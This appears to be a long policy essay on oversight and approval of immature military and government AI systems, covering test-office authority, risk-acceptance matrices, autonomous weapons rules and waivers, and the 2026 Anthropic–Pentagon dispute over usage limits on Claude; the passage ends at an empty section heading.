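The Pentagon has had its own independent check since 1983, when Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in a letter objecting to recent cuts, says the Senate voted 91 to 5 for it after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed its tests. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must tell Congress the reasons for any dismissal. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces the statute, which makes the director independent of the officials who buy weapons and lets the director take concerns directly to the secretary of defense without anyone's approval.

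The director's strongest power is over testing. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code bars operational testing of a major program until the director approves the test plan, including its funding, in writing. The director also decides how many copies of the system the department must buy for the tests. The contractor's employees can't take part unless they would also help run the system in combat, and a computer simulation alone doesn't count as operational testing.

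After the tests, the director has much less control. The director sends the secretary and Congress the same report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. Officials can't make the final decision to go beyond a small first production run until the report arrives, but they may then buy the weapon in quantity even if the director reports that it doesn't work.

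The department can also deploy the system before the report exists, in which case the director only has to submit the report as soon as practicable after the decision. So the office can veto bad test plans but can only give formal advice on everything that follows, which is much less authority than NASA's technical authorities have.

Even these rules often don't cover AI software. They apply to "major defense acquisition programs", and the National Academies noted that the Pentagon doesn't treat programs on its separate software pathway as major ones. But the legal definition also includes any program that the director designates, so a determined director could perhaps designate the vehicle model and approve only a test plan that includes flights in the rain. The commander could still deploy the model after seeing the results.

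### The cut of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It then had 94 people, 82 of them civilians, according to a defense official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*. Hegseth cited an internal review that had found "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of new systems. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the cut would also show "greater trust" in the military services.

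Some accounts make the cut look deeper because they start from the number of authorized civilian positions, which was 126 according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office has since recovered a little. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 civilian positions in January 2026, up from 30 in June 2025. The cyber team has nearly recovered, falling from 10 positions to 5 and then rising to 9, but the land warfare team fell from 19 to 4 and has only reached 5.

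The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Not all of that fall came from the staff cuts. Some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee others. In February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 projects on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route, a fast track for prototypes and quick fielding. Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to oversee more of these projects.

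GAO concluded that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programs than before, some in fields they didn't know, and that the services might use the middle tier to avoid operational tests. The staff lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor kept the data and Hegseth had ended contractor support. The auditors warned of a greater risk that weapons with undocumented faults would reach troops. They didn't identify a case in which that had happened, but such cases would be hard to detect with fewer people looking for faults.

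The law still requires the director's written approval before a major program can start operational testing. A smaller office could become a bottleneck, which would defeat one purpose of the cut. A former senior official raised the same concern with DefenseScoop and also questioned how the cut would affect testing of AI and autonomous systems.

By the end of July 2026 the office had taken its annual reports off its public website, including those posted years earlier. Readers now need a department-issued card to see them. An official said adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That worry has some basis, since AI is good at combining scattered facts. But an office whose main power is to report loses some of its influence when voters,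 journalists and outside engineers can't read its reports.

Congress has partly pushed back. In December 2025 it required the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties and hire help from federally funded research centers. In the same act, it told the director to make sure operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. A director could read that as a reason to test earlier and more usefully, but a secretary could also cite it against a director who is holding up a program.

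### Who had authority over AI testing in the Air Force

In 2023 a National Academies committee found that nobody below the civilian secretary and the two service chiefs had the authority to make the necessary changes to AI testing in the Air Force and Space Force. The Air Force had named a chief of AI test and operations in 2022, which the committee considered sensible, but that officer commanded a single test group and couldn't direct the rest of the service.

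The committee recommended that a general or top civilian executive with experience in both AI and testing serve as a senior "champion" for AI testing, with funding and authority from the secretary. The champion would set up the governance of AI testing across the service and build testing into programs from the start. The committee didn't ask for a veto over individual deployments, so its study only partly supports requiring an independent technical body to agree first. It found a lack of authority to organize good tests, a problem that comes before the question of who should be able to act on the results.

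The larger changes since then have come from the Pentagon rather than the Air Force. They include the 2025 guidebook on testing AI, the cut to the central test office and the appointment of a single chief technology officer. None of them created the Air Force official the committee wanted. The gap the committee found matters more now because the department has moved more of the responsibility for testing to the services.

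### The cost of saying no

The most serious objection to independent concurrence is that the expert isn't blamed for the harm delay causes. In the version of the vehicle example where the model beats the analysts, a six-month delay meant about 390 more missed vehicles. Nobody would blame the engineer who refused to sign for those misses, while a single well-publicized accident could end that engineer's career. The expert will therefore tend to err toward caution, for much the same reason that the manager errs toward speed.

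Schmidt and Guertin (2025), two former directors of the test office, dispute that speed and testing are opposed. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, they argue that cutting tests can slow adoption because commanders hesitate to use equipment whose limits they don't know. They expect this to matter more with AI, because users may misjudge when to trust it. Both men are defending an office they used to run, and their argument can't settle the empirical question of how much delay independent testing causes. Even if they are right about testing in general, a particular expert can still demand more tests than necessary.

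NASA's current directive contains a partial remedy. Senior officials set the acceptable level of risk, and the technical authority then judges whether the evidence shows that the program is within it. For the vehicle model, the commander's superiors might decide in advance that it must do at least as well as trained analysts in the same weather. The engineer would only have to say whether the tests had shown that. People who answer for the mission would make the tradeoff between speed and error, and the engineer couldn't raise the standard later out of nervousness. Giving the engineer a deadline would also help, as would requiring the engineer to state in any refusal what further evidence would change the decision.

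Funding is the other recurring weakness. NASA's history suggests that safety staff who are paid by a program lose much of their independence, even if the organization chart shows them as separate. The Pentagon only partly separates test oversight from program money. The director's office has its own budget, but by law each program pays for its own operational tests. The director must approve the funding in the test plan, so a program can't openly underfund a test as long as someone in the office knows enough to notice.

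Central funding protects the experts from program managers but not from the head of the department or agency. The test office had its own budget, a Senate-confirmed director, and a legal right to speak to the secretary. It still lost about half its staff because the secretary wanted faster delivery. NASA's technical authorities would be just as vulnerable to an administrator who wanted the same. Only Congress can protect such an office from the head of its department, and its December 2025 funding requirement has not restored the test office to its former size.

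Keeping testers independent is harder with AI than it was with submarines. The National Academies concluded that testing AI takes far closer and more continuous cooperation among designers, testers and users than testing older equipment did. They also warned that treating AI requirements like hardware requirements would cause unnecessary delay. Testers who spend months with a development team will learn where its model fails, but they may also come to share the team's hopes for it. A project could adapt the Navy's arrangement by letting some testers work inside the project every day and having someone else sign the approval. Both the testers and the person who signs would need to understand machine learning, and the Pentagon is short of people who do.

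## The level of approval should rise with the risk

AI systems can be sorted by the harm they could do, so that a manager close to the project accepts small risks and only the most senior officials can accept grave ones. The US military, the British Ministry of Defence and the White House budget office have all built rules on this idea. If every system instead needed the signature of somebody who understands machine learning, the few people who qualify would spend much of their time on low-risk software, such as tools that summarize meetings.

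The level of approval should rise with the risk partly because senior officials have limited time. A deputy secretary who had to approve every chatbot would either review them carelessly or delay them all. Also, when a decision could kill people, the person who signs off on it should be senior enough to answer for it in public and to cancel the project if the risk is too great.

Governments can combine this approach with sponsor control or expert concurrence. For instance, the sponsor could decide alone about minor tools but need an outside expert's agreement for dangerous ones. Somebody has to rate each system's risk honestly, because the rating determines who decides.

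### Severity, probability and the official who signs

The US military was rating accident risks this way long before it used machine learning. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, describes the method. Engineers list the ways a system could cause an accident, then rate each one for severity and probability. An accident is "catastrophic" if it could kill somebody, for example, and "negligible" if nobody would miss a day's work. Engineers then look up the two ratings in a matrix, although people often describe the result as severity times probability. NDIA, a defense industry association, reproduces the matrix in a briefing on the standard.

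| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The Pentagon's acquisition rules let program managers accept low and medium risks. A serious risk goes to the executive responsible for a group of programs, and a high risk goes to the top acquisition official of the military service. The users' representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, according to AcqNotes' *element 7 accept risk and document*, which reprints part of the standard.

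Since March 2007, the responsible official has had to sign to accept the risk before the project exposes people, equipment or surroundings to the danger. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a briefing on these decisions, covers tests and demonstrations as well as fielding, so a commander couldn't avoid the signature by calling a deployment a field test. If accident reports later show the risk is greater than the engineers thought, an official has to accept it again at the new level.

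In the vehicle example, suppose the model marks a friendly truck as an enemy one and troops fire on it. Somebody could die, so the severity is catastrophic, and the risk is at least medium unless engineers remove the danger. Who can accept that risk depends on the accident's probability. If the team rates it improbable, the program manager can accept the risk. If the team rates it remote, the decision goes one level up, and if they rate it occasional, it goes to the top of the service.

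The team would have trouble choosing between "remote" and "improbable" because nobody has measured how often the model mislabels vehicles. In the standard's sample figures, a remote accident has a chance of less than one in 1,000, and an improbable one less than one in a million. If testers flew 3,000 times without seeing the accident, they could be 95 percent confident that its chance per flight was below about one in 1,000. To be as confident that it was below one in a million, they would need about 3 million flights without the accident. An "improbable" rating would therefore have to rest on an argument, most likely that analysts check every mark before anyone fires.

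For software, the standard has a second method that avoids guessing at probabilities. Engineers rate how much control the software has over the danger, and that rating determines how much safety work they must do. If analysts use the vehicle model's marks as one source of information among several, the risk is medium even if the team skips that work. If the model selects targets for a weapon that fires without an operator, skipping the work makes the risk high. The same model, with the same error rate, could therefore need approval from a program manager or from the service's top acquisition official, depending on how it is used.

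The standard is less suited to the problem of vehicles that the model misses in rain. It was written for accidents, and troops killed by an enemy that nobody spotted would normally count as combat losses. The program manager could therefore complete the matrix correctly without addressing the model's poor results in rain.

Some rules limit how far a team can manipulate the scale. Air Force program offices may add numbers to the probability levels but may not change the severity definitions, according to NDIA (2014). A team therefore can't redefine "catastrophic," although it can still underestimate the probability.

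The standard may change soon. GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists an amended version from September 2023 as current. According to a 2024 briefing published by NDIA, reviewers had found 62 gaps in the standard, and the Air Force would prepare a successor, MIL-STD-882F, if the reviewing group and its superiors agreed.

### Britain's ethical risk ratings

The British Ministry of Defence applies the same idea to a wider range of dangers. Under its directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating. The rating combines the impact and likelihood of problems such as harm to people, bias, unreliability and unclear responsibility.

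The armed service or other body that runs the project approves minor and moderate risks, and can delegate that approval further. Major risks need department-wide oversight, for example by the committee that approves investments. The ministry's second most senior civil servant approves severe and critical risks or, in exceptional cases, refers them to ministers. A project can therefore reach ministers because of its ethical risk, even if it costs too little to need their attention for that reason alone. The directive doesn't cover ordinary office tools when little depends on their output.

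The ministry's rules explicitly cover software that recognizes objects in surveillance images. When AI replaces human work, the team must also consider whether the existing performance targets still apply. For the vehicle model, this would at least raise the question of how well analysts recognize vehicles in the rain. If the model helped select weapons targets, it would receive special attention under the rules, and the central AI policy unit would have to be told if the risk was high enough.

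The rating is based on residual risk, which assumes that the safeguards "are in place and working as intended". This is reasonable for a mature system, since ignoring safeguards that work would overstate the risk, but often nobody has shown that an immature system's safeguards work. A team could list "analysts check every mark" as a safeguard and lower the rating, even if tired analysts approve most marks without looking closely.

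Under the directive, if severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the people responsible must safely halt development or deployment until they can manage the risk. A system in operation that behaves outside acceptable bounds must be taken out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

Each major defense organization must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure these processes exist. When a project passes from developers to an operational unit, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. The organizations' executive boards send the second most senior civil servant an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check.

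The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarizes the officers' reports after about a year. Seventeen organizations had appointed one, including the Army and the agency that makes nautical charts. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and some had adapted the ministry's assurance process to their own work. All the statements cited a shortage of suitably qualified people. The ministry said its implementation was at a "formative stage" but that the level of governance matched the amount of AI in use.

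That conclusion is hard to check because the ministry was summarizing its own officers' accounts of their organizations, and it didn't publish how many systems received each rating, how many went to ministers or whether anyone rejected a system. It said organizations manage risks "at the lowest appropriate level" to balance speed against safeguards. The officers also don't test or certify systems, so appointing them doesn't provide the independent technical judgment that NASA requires.

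### Senior approval for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's strictest rules for AI apply to weapons that choose their own targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

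Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Any one of the three can block a weapon unless the deputy secretary waives the review.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
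| Human judgment | The design leaves room for it | Demonstrations show that the system, training and tactics allow it |
| Testing | Plans cover realistic conditions and enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in those conditions |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards and monitoring are in place, and engineers can correct bad behavior quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

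Several groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review, the largest being semi-autonomous weapons. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against fast or massed attacks are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as missiles or drones. Some jammers and other weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment are exempt too. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles.

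The vehicle model wouldn't need senior approval if it only marked images for analysts, because it wouldn't be a weapon. Connecting it to a missile would make it part of a weapon system, but it still wouldn't need senior approval as long as an operator picked each target. If the missile could fire at any truck the model found, the system would need both approvals.

A new algorithm can also trigger another review if it makes the weapon substantially different from what officials approved. The same goes for changes in the mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. Retraining the vehicle model on a few wet-weather images might not trigger a review, but using it in a different climate or against a different kind of target probably would.

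"Fielding" in the directive means putting a weapon into operational use, including as a prototype. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count. A weapon that already has approval for development can therefore go through field tests with troops before the second review. This is sensible, since the reviewers need the results, but the boundary between an experiment and operational use becomes important, because in a war zone it would be tempting to call a deployment an experiment.

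### The waiver for urgent need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver. An under secretary who expected to lose the argument in the review could therefore ask the deputy secretary to waive it. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set a time limit for waivers.

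The waiver removes only the two senior approvals. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review by the military service still apply. But the military could deploy the weapon without any of the three senior officials checking whether the testing had been good enough.

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as reproduced in AGORA, requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of each waiver. The secretary must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified but may include a classified annex.

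Because the notice can arrive after the weapon is in use, Congress can't rely on it to prevent a bad deployment. But a deputy secretary who has to write down a reason may be more careful, and lawmakers who see the same reason repeatedly could hold hearings or restrict funds. A separate law requires an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### The revision due in September 2026

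Memorandum 11 ordered a revision of the directive by early September 2026 and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the changes are not publicly known and the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules. If the secretary changes the directive, the law requires a notice to the defense committees within 30 days, with an explanation.

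Senator Ruben Gallego had objected to the deadline in a June letter, described in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. He asked what analysis supported such a fast revision and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. The United States could also lose access to foreign bases or airspace after an accident, which would give an adversary a reason to try to cause one by manipulating a weapon.

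Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive in the Biden administration, was less worried. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he told NOTUS that the military would prioritize reliable weapons, but also that it would be useful for Congress to legally require human judgment over the use of force. He seems right about reliability when weapons might hit their own side, because troops have good reason to demand it, but the incentive is weaker when the people at risk are foreign civilians.

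According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can mean deciding when and where to use a weapon without choosing each target. A defense official overstated this requirement when telling NOTUS that the directive keeps a human operator "in the loop".

A Senate bill from June would have put some of the directive's testing and reporting rules into law, so the secretary could no longer rewrite them and the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive them.

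### High-impact AI in civilian agencies

Civilian agencies mostly use two levels of risk. In its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, the White House's Office of Management and Budget set extra requirements for "high-impact" AI. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems. According to a Homeland Security glossary that refers to the memorandum, as reported by MeriTalk, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on matters such as civil rights, health or access to government services.

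If a model flags benefit claims as possible fraud and officials deny claims mainly because of the flags, the use is high-impact. The agency then has to test the model before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who use it and give claimants a way to appeal. If the model only ranks claims for investigators who reach their own conclusions, the agency may be able to classify the use as ordinary. The classification depends largely on whether the investigators' judgment is really independent, which is difficult to tell from a description of the process.

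An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the extra requirements for a particular system. The officer must explain in writing why meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must track its waivers and report them to the budget office. These limits are meaningful because the officer has to give a reason specific to the system and can't exempt a whole class of projects.

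Homeland Security's September 2026 revision goes further by letting the department's chief AI officer waive prohibitions the department set for itself. One of these bars officials from relying solely on AI output to arrest or search people, seize property, impose civil penalties or deny benefits. The officer must coordinate with other relevant officials, but neither the secretary nor an outside body has to agree.

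Waiving the department's ban wouldn't by itself permit an arrest based only on a face-recognition match, because the law and the government-wide rules on high-impact AI would still apply. But the chief AI officer, who can waive the ban, can also waive some of the government-wide requirements, and the memorandum makes the same officer responsible for promoting the use of AI in the agency.

The department also changed when human oversight is mandatory. The January 2025 version required it for AI that affected safety or rights and for AI used in significant or final agency decisions. The new version requires it for high-impact AI. The two will often overlap, but an office that says its AI is not a principal basis for a decision now has a stronger argument that oversight is not mandatory.

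### When a changed model needs a new approval

Even a fair rating goes out of date if the model or its surroundings change. Someone has to notice the change, decide whether it matters and, if so, send the system back to the right official. According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026), the Pentagon's main process for buying software doesn't clearly define when that should happen.

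Lugo and Davis applied the planning rules to two invented programs. One combined camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was a conventional program that planned fuel-efficient flights from known data. By comparing the two, they could separate problems specific to AI from gaps that would affect any software. They judged whether official guidance on data, testing, cybersecurity, maintenance and human oversight was explicit, partial or absent.

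For the targeting program, only the guidance on testing was explicit, and even that depended on the team finding supplementary documents. Guidance in the other four areas was partial. The maintenance rules called for monitoring but didn't set how far performance could fall before the team had to retrain the model or seek a new authorization. The Pentagon had published many principles on human oversight, but it didn't require an official to check at any point in planning that operators could override the system.

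In the vehicle example, the team might train a new version on wet-weather images and find that it does better in rain but worse in snow. Without a clear trigger for review, they could release it as a routine update without anyone having decided to accept the greater risk in snow. Lugo and Davis recommend that teams specify in advance what would require monitoring, retraining, a return to the old version or new approval. The flight-planning program didn't need such detailed rules, because engineers could check its calculations against known inputs.

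The study is better evidence of gaps in the written rules than of failures in practice. The programs were fictional, the analysis stopped at the planning stage, and one person with defense acquisition experience made all the judgments. A capable program office might fill the gaps itself, but some evidence suggests that offices don't always do so. Three of ten project officials told congressional auditors they didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

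A later Pentagon instruction, which took effect in September 2026, requires a person to review and approve any changes that AI makes to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record the models and important datasets they use to write or test software. These rules should make some changes easier to trace. But they mainly concern AI that helps programmers, and a vehicle model can get worse in use even if nobody changes its code.

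### Whoever rates the risk chooses the approver

This approach's most basic weakness is that the people proposing a system usually make the first judgment about its risk. Their own program manager can approve it if they rate the mislabeled truck as improbable, but if they rate it as remote, they have to persuade an executive who is also responsible for other programs, and perhaps wait. They can choose the lower rating without lying, because the evidence for an immature system is usually thin enough to support either one.

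Classification can have the same effect. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), some weapons that are technically able to act autonomously are fielded as semi-autonomous because policy forbids operators from using that ability. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if nobody intends it to work autonomously in any mode, so the exemption depends heavily on the stated intention. Commanders must get the required approval before later using the weapon autonomously, but it is much easier to order troops to use a weapon differently than to order its redesign.

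The directive has a partial safeguard. Pentagon acquisition guidance is supposed to require a record of why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. A working group that includes lawyers and a representative of the independent test office can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only if the military service or agency asks. Reviewers who could examine exempt weapons without being asked would be a better check.

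Another model is NASA's current directive, under which a technical authority checks whether the official accepting a risk is senior enough. The Pentagon could have an engineer outside the program confirm the risk rating of any AI system that might kill somebody. For less dangerous systems, a central office could check a random sample of ratings. That would take far fewer experts than reviewing every project, and teams would know that somebody might check a low rating.

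Random checks wouldn't solve the problem of waivers, because an official can grant one without disputing the risk rating. The deputy secretary can accept that an autonomous weapon is dangerous and still grant a waiver because the need is urgent. At Homeland Security, the chief AI officer can accept that the department prohibits a use and still allow it. Both are more senior than an ordinary program manager, which satisfies the principle that more senior officials should decide on graver risks. But seniority doesn't make them independent, since the deputy secretary serves a secretary who has made speed a priority, and the chief AI officer is supposed to expand the use of AI.

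Removing waivers altogether would be a mistake, because an army under attack may need an unfinished defensive weapon within days, and a rule written in peacetime can't anticipate every emergency. Waivers are easier to justify if they expire, apply to one named system and require the safeguards that are still practical, such as a human operator who approves each shot. The rules could also require an official from outside the project to agree, with a short deadline so that the official couldn't block the waiver by doing nothing.

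Approval systems also tend to cover only the risk of using something. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memorandum in which Hegseth tried to correct this for defenses against drones. Commanders should also weigh the risk of delay. Where tests show a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant temporary or conditional approval while the remaining paperwork continues. Refusals need a signed explanation, and requests unanswered after 30 days go to the secretary's front office.

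It is reasonable for a commander to consider the harm of delay, especially when a device might stop an attack. But if the tests of an immature system such as the vehicle model are unfinished, the commander will be weighing the visible harm of waiting against errors that nobody has measured.

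## The developer should be able to limit or withhold its system

The company that built the vehicle model probably knows more than the commander about where it fails. Developers argue that they are therefore entitled to refuse to supply a system for a task it can't yet perform reliably, and to write that refusal into the contract.

In early 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for two purposes. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and two courts have since ruled in opposite ways under different laws.

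### Anthropic's two limits

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave reliability as the main reason for one of Anthropic's limits, on the use of its AI in fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that such weapons may one day be critical to national defense, but that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He said Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk, and that it had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

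Amodei also objected to mass surveillance of Americans, which he called incompatible with democratic values. AI can combine records that the government may legally buy, such as people's movements and web browsing, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that this is legal only because the law hasn't caught up. Better models would weaken his case against autonomous weapons, but they would make this kind of surveillance easier.

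The two arguments overlap a little. Amodei also wrote that autonomous weapons can't be trusted to show the judgment of trained troops and need safeguards that don't exist yet, and greater accuracy alone wouldn't solve that. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes emails in which he warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a reliability problem.

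Only the reliability argument is about immature systems. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and where they fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing the military's expertise in running operations. It is sensible for the developer to judge the model and the military to judge operations. But in his public statement he gave no error rate and named no test that Claude would have to pass before Anthropic lifted the limit. A buyer could more easily accept a limit that would end once the model met a stated standard. The company in the vehicle example might agree to supply its model for targeting once tests showed that it mistook friendly trucks for enemy ones no more often than trained analysts did.

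### The government's case

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, told an audience in March that the AI contracts he inherited contained dozens of restrictions covering commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America. He said one barred planning an operation that might lead to explosions, and that the model could "just stop in the middle of an operation" if an operator broke the terms of service. He didn't name the supplier, but iTnews notes that Claude was then the only AI model on the department's classified systems.

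Michael argued that such terms let a company make choices that belong to the government. In a podcast interview reported in NDTV Profit's *'Can't Use AI To Defend From Missile Attack'*, he said the Pentagon doesn't let Boeing or Lockheed decide where it flies the planes it buys. He also described a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves two minutes to intercept it, too little time for a person with a joystick. He said Anthropic's answer was essentially to call the company when it happened.

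The missile example shows why limits written in advance can be hard to apply. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a ban on lethal autonomous warfare covers software that shoots down an unmanned missile, and a crew with two minutes can't consult a lawyer. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues more broadly that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump.

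The comparison with aircraft partly favors developers. Boeing doesn't choose where its planes go, but it does tell pilots how fast they can safely fly. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons resembles a maximum speed. Its limit on surveillance is closer to choosing the destination, because Anthropic would object even if Claude did the job perfectly. But a military pilot can exceed the maximum speed in an emergency, while Anthropic wanted a limit that only Anthropic could lift.

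Some of Michael's examples also appear out of date. Anthropic had agreed during the talks to drop most of its restrictions, leaving only the two limits in dispute. Michael still cited a ban on battlefield management in a November 2026 CNBC interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The court evidence weakens the fear of a sudden shutdown. Once Anthropic has delivered a model for a national security system, it can't access, alter or switch off the model, or see what users ask. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government didn't rebut this. The government's lawyers later said that real-time access wasn't their true concern, and turned to the risk that Anthropic might tamper with the next version. A delivered model can still refuse a request because of how its developer trained it, and a refusal in the middle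 of a mission would leave an operator just as stuck as a shutdown would. Testers can look for such refusals before deployment, but they can't be sure of finding them all.

### Decision sovereignty

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) states the government's concern more generally. It defines decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep control of six parts of any decision that uses AI. An officer may approve every action and still lack real control if a supplier has already determined which options the software offers. In Claude's case, control was divided roughly as follows.

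| Kind of control | What the state should decide | Who held it over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | The Pentagon, except for the two barred uses |
| Routing | Which model or reviewer handles a task, and what the backup is | The Pentagon, but it had no other model on classified systems |
| Version | When to upgrade, freeze or go back to an older model | The Pentagon, although only Anthropic could train the next one |
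| Constraint | What the model refuses, and what goes to a superior | Partly Anthropic, through training and the contract |
| Audit | What the logs record and who can review them | Mostly the Pentagon, since Anthropic couldn't see its prompts |
| Action | Who gives final approval | The Pentagon, although Michael says Anthropic wanted a call before any exception |

Wei and Shu list five ways a supplier can gain influence without meaning harm. It can build refusals into a model, change the model in an update, withdraw it, or leave users unable to find out why the model refused a request. Military staff may also gradually adapt their expectations to what a dominant model will and won't do.

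Wei and Shu's remedy is to make models replaceable. The state would own the software that assigns tasks, applies the rules, keeps the logs and requires human approval, and suppliers' models would plug into it. Wei and Shu ran no experiments, and they are promoting their own design, whose details they keep secret. Still, if the Pentagon could switch suppliers in a day, Anthropic's refusal would inconvenience the military but not stop it. Anthropic would also lose most of its influence, because a competitor could accept the use that Anthropic considers unsafe and supply the model instead.

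### How the talks failed

The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic's limits for some time before objecting to them. It granted the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and began using a government version of Claude in March 2025. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

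That fall, while discussing the use of Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". In his January memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the supplier can't forbid anything the law allows. In practice, the government's lawyers decide what the system may do, unless Congress or a court steps in.

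Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft wording from December to early March. Michael's concerns grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, apparently the January raid that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said no supplier would hold a veto over the department, and he gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its limits on use. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger and the other its product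 as essential.

Michael offered, on the Pentagon's behalf, to acknowledge in writing the laws against military surveillance of Americans and the department's existing policies on autonomous weapons, according to CBS News' *As Pentagon-Anthropic feud risks boiling over, military says it's made compromises*. He also invited Anthropic to join the Pentagon's AI ethics board. He saw no need to go further, because law and policy already barred both uses. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said. Anthropic replied that the accompanying legal wording would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

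Anthropic had good reason to doubt that existing weapons policy would be enough, since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to choose each target. The Pentagon could also rewrite the directive, and the White House ordered it to do so a little over three months later.

On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on them. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later, and also ordered every company that does business with the military to stop all business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

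### What each court decided

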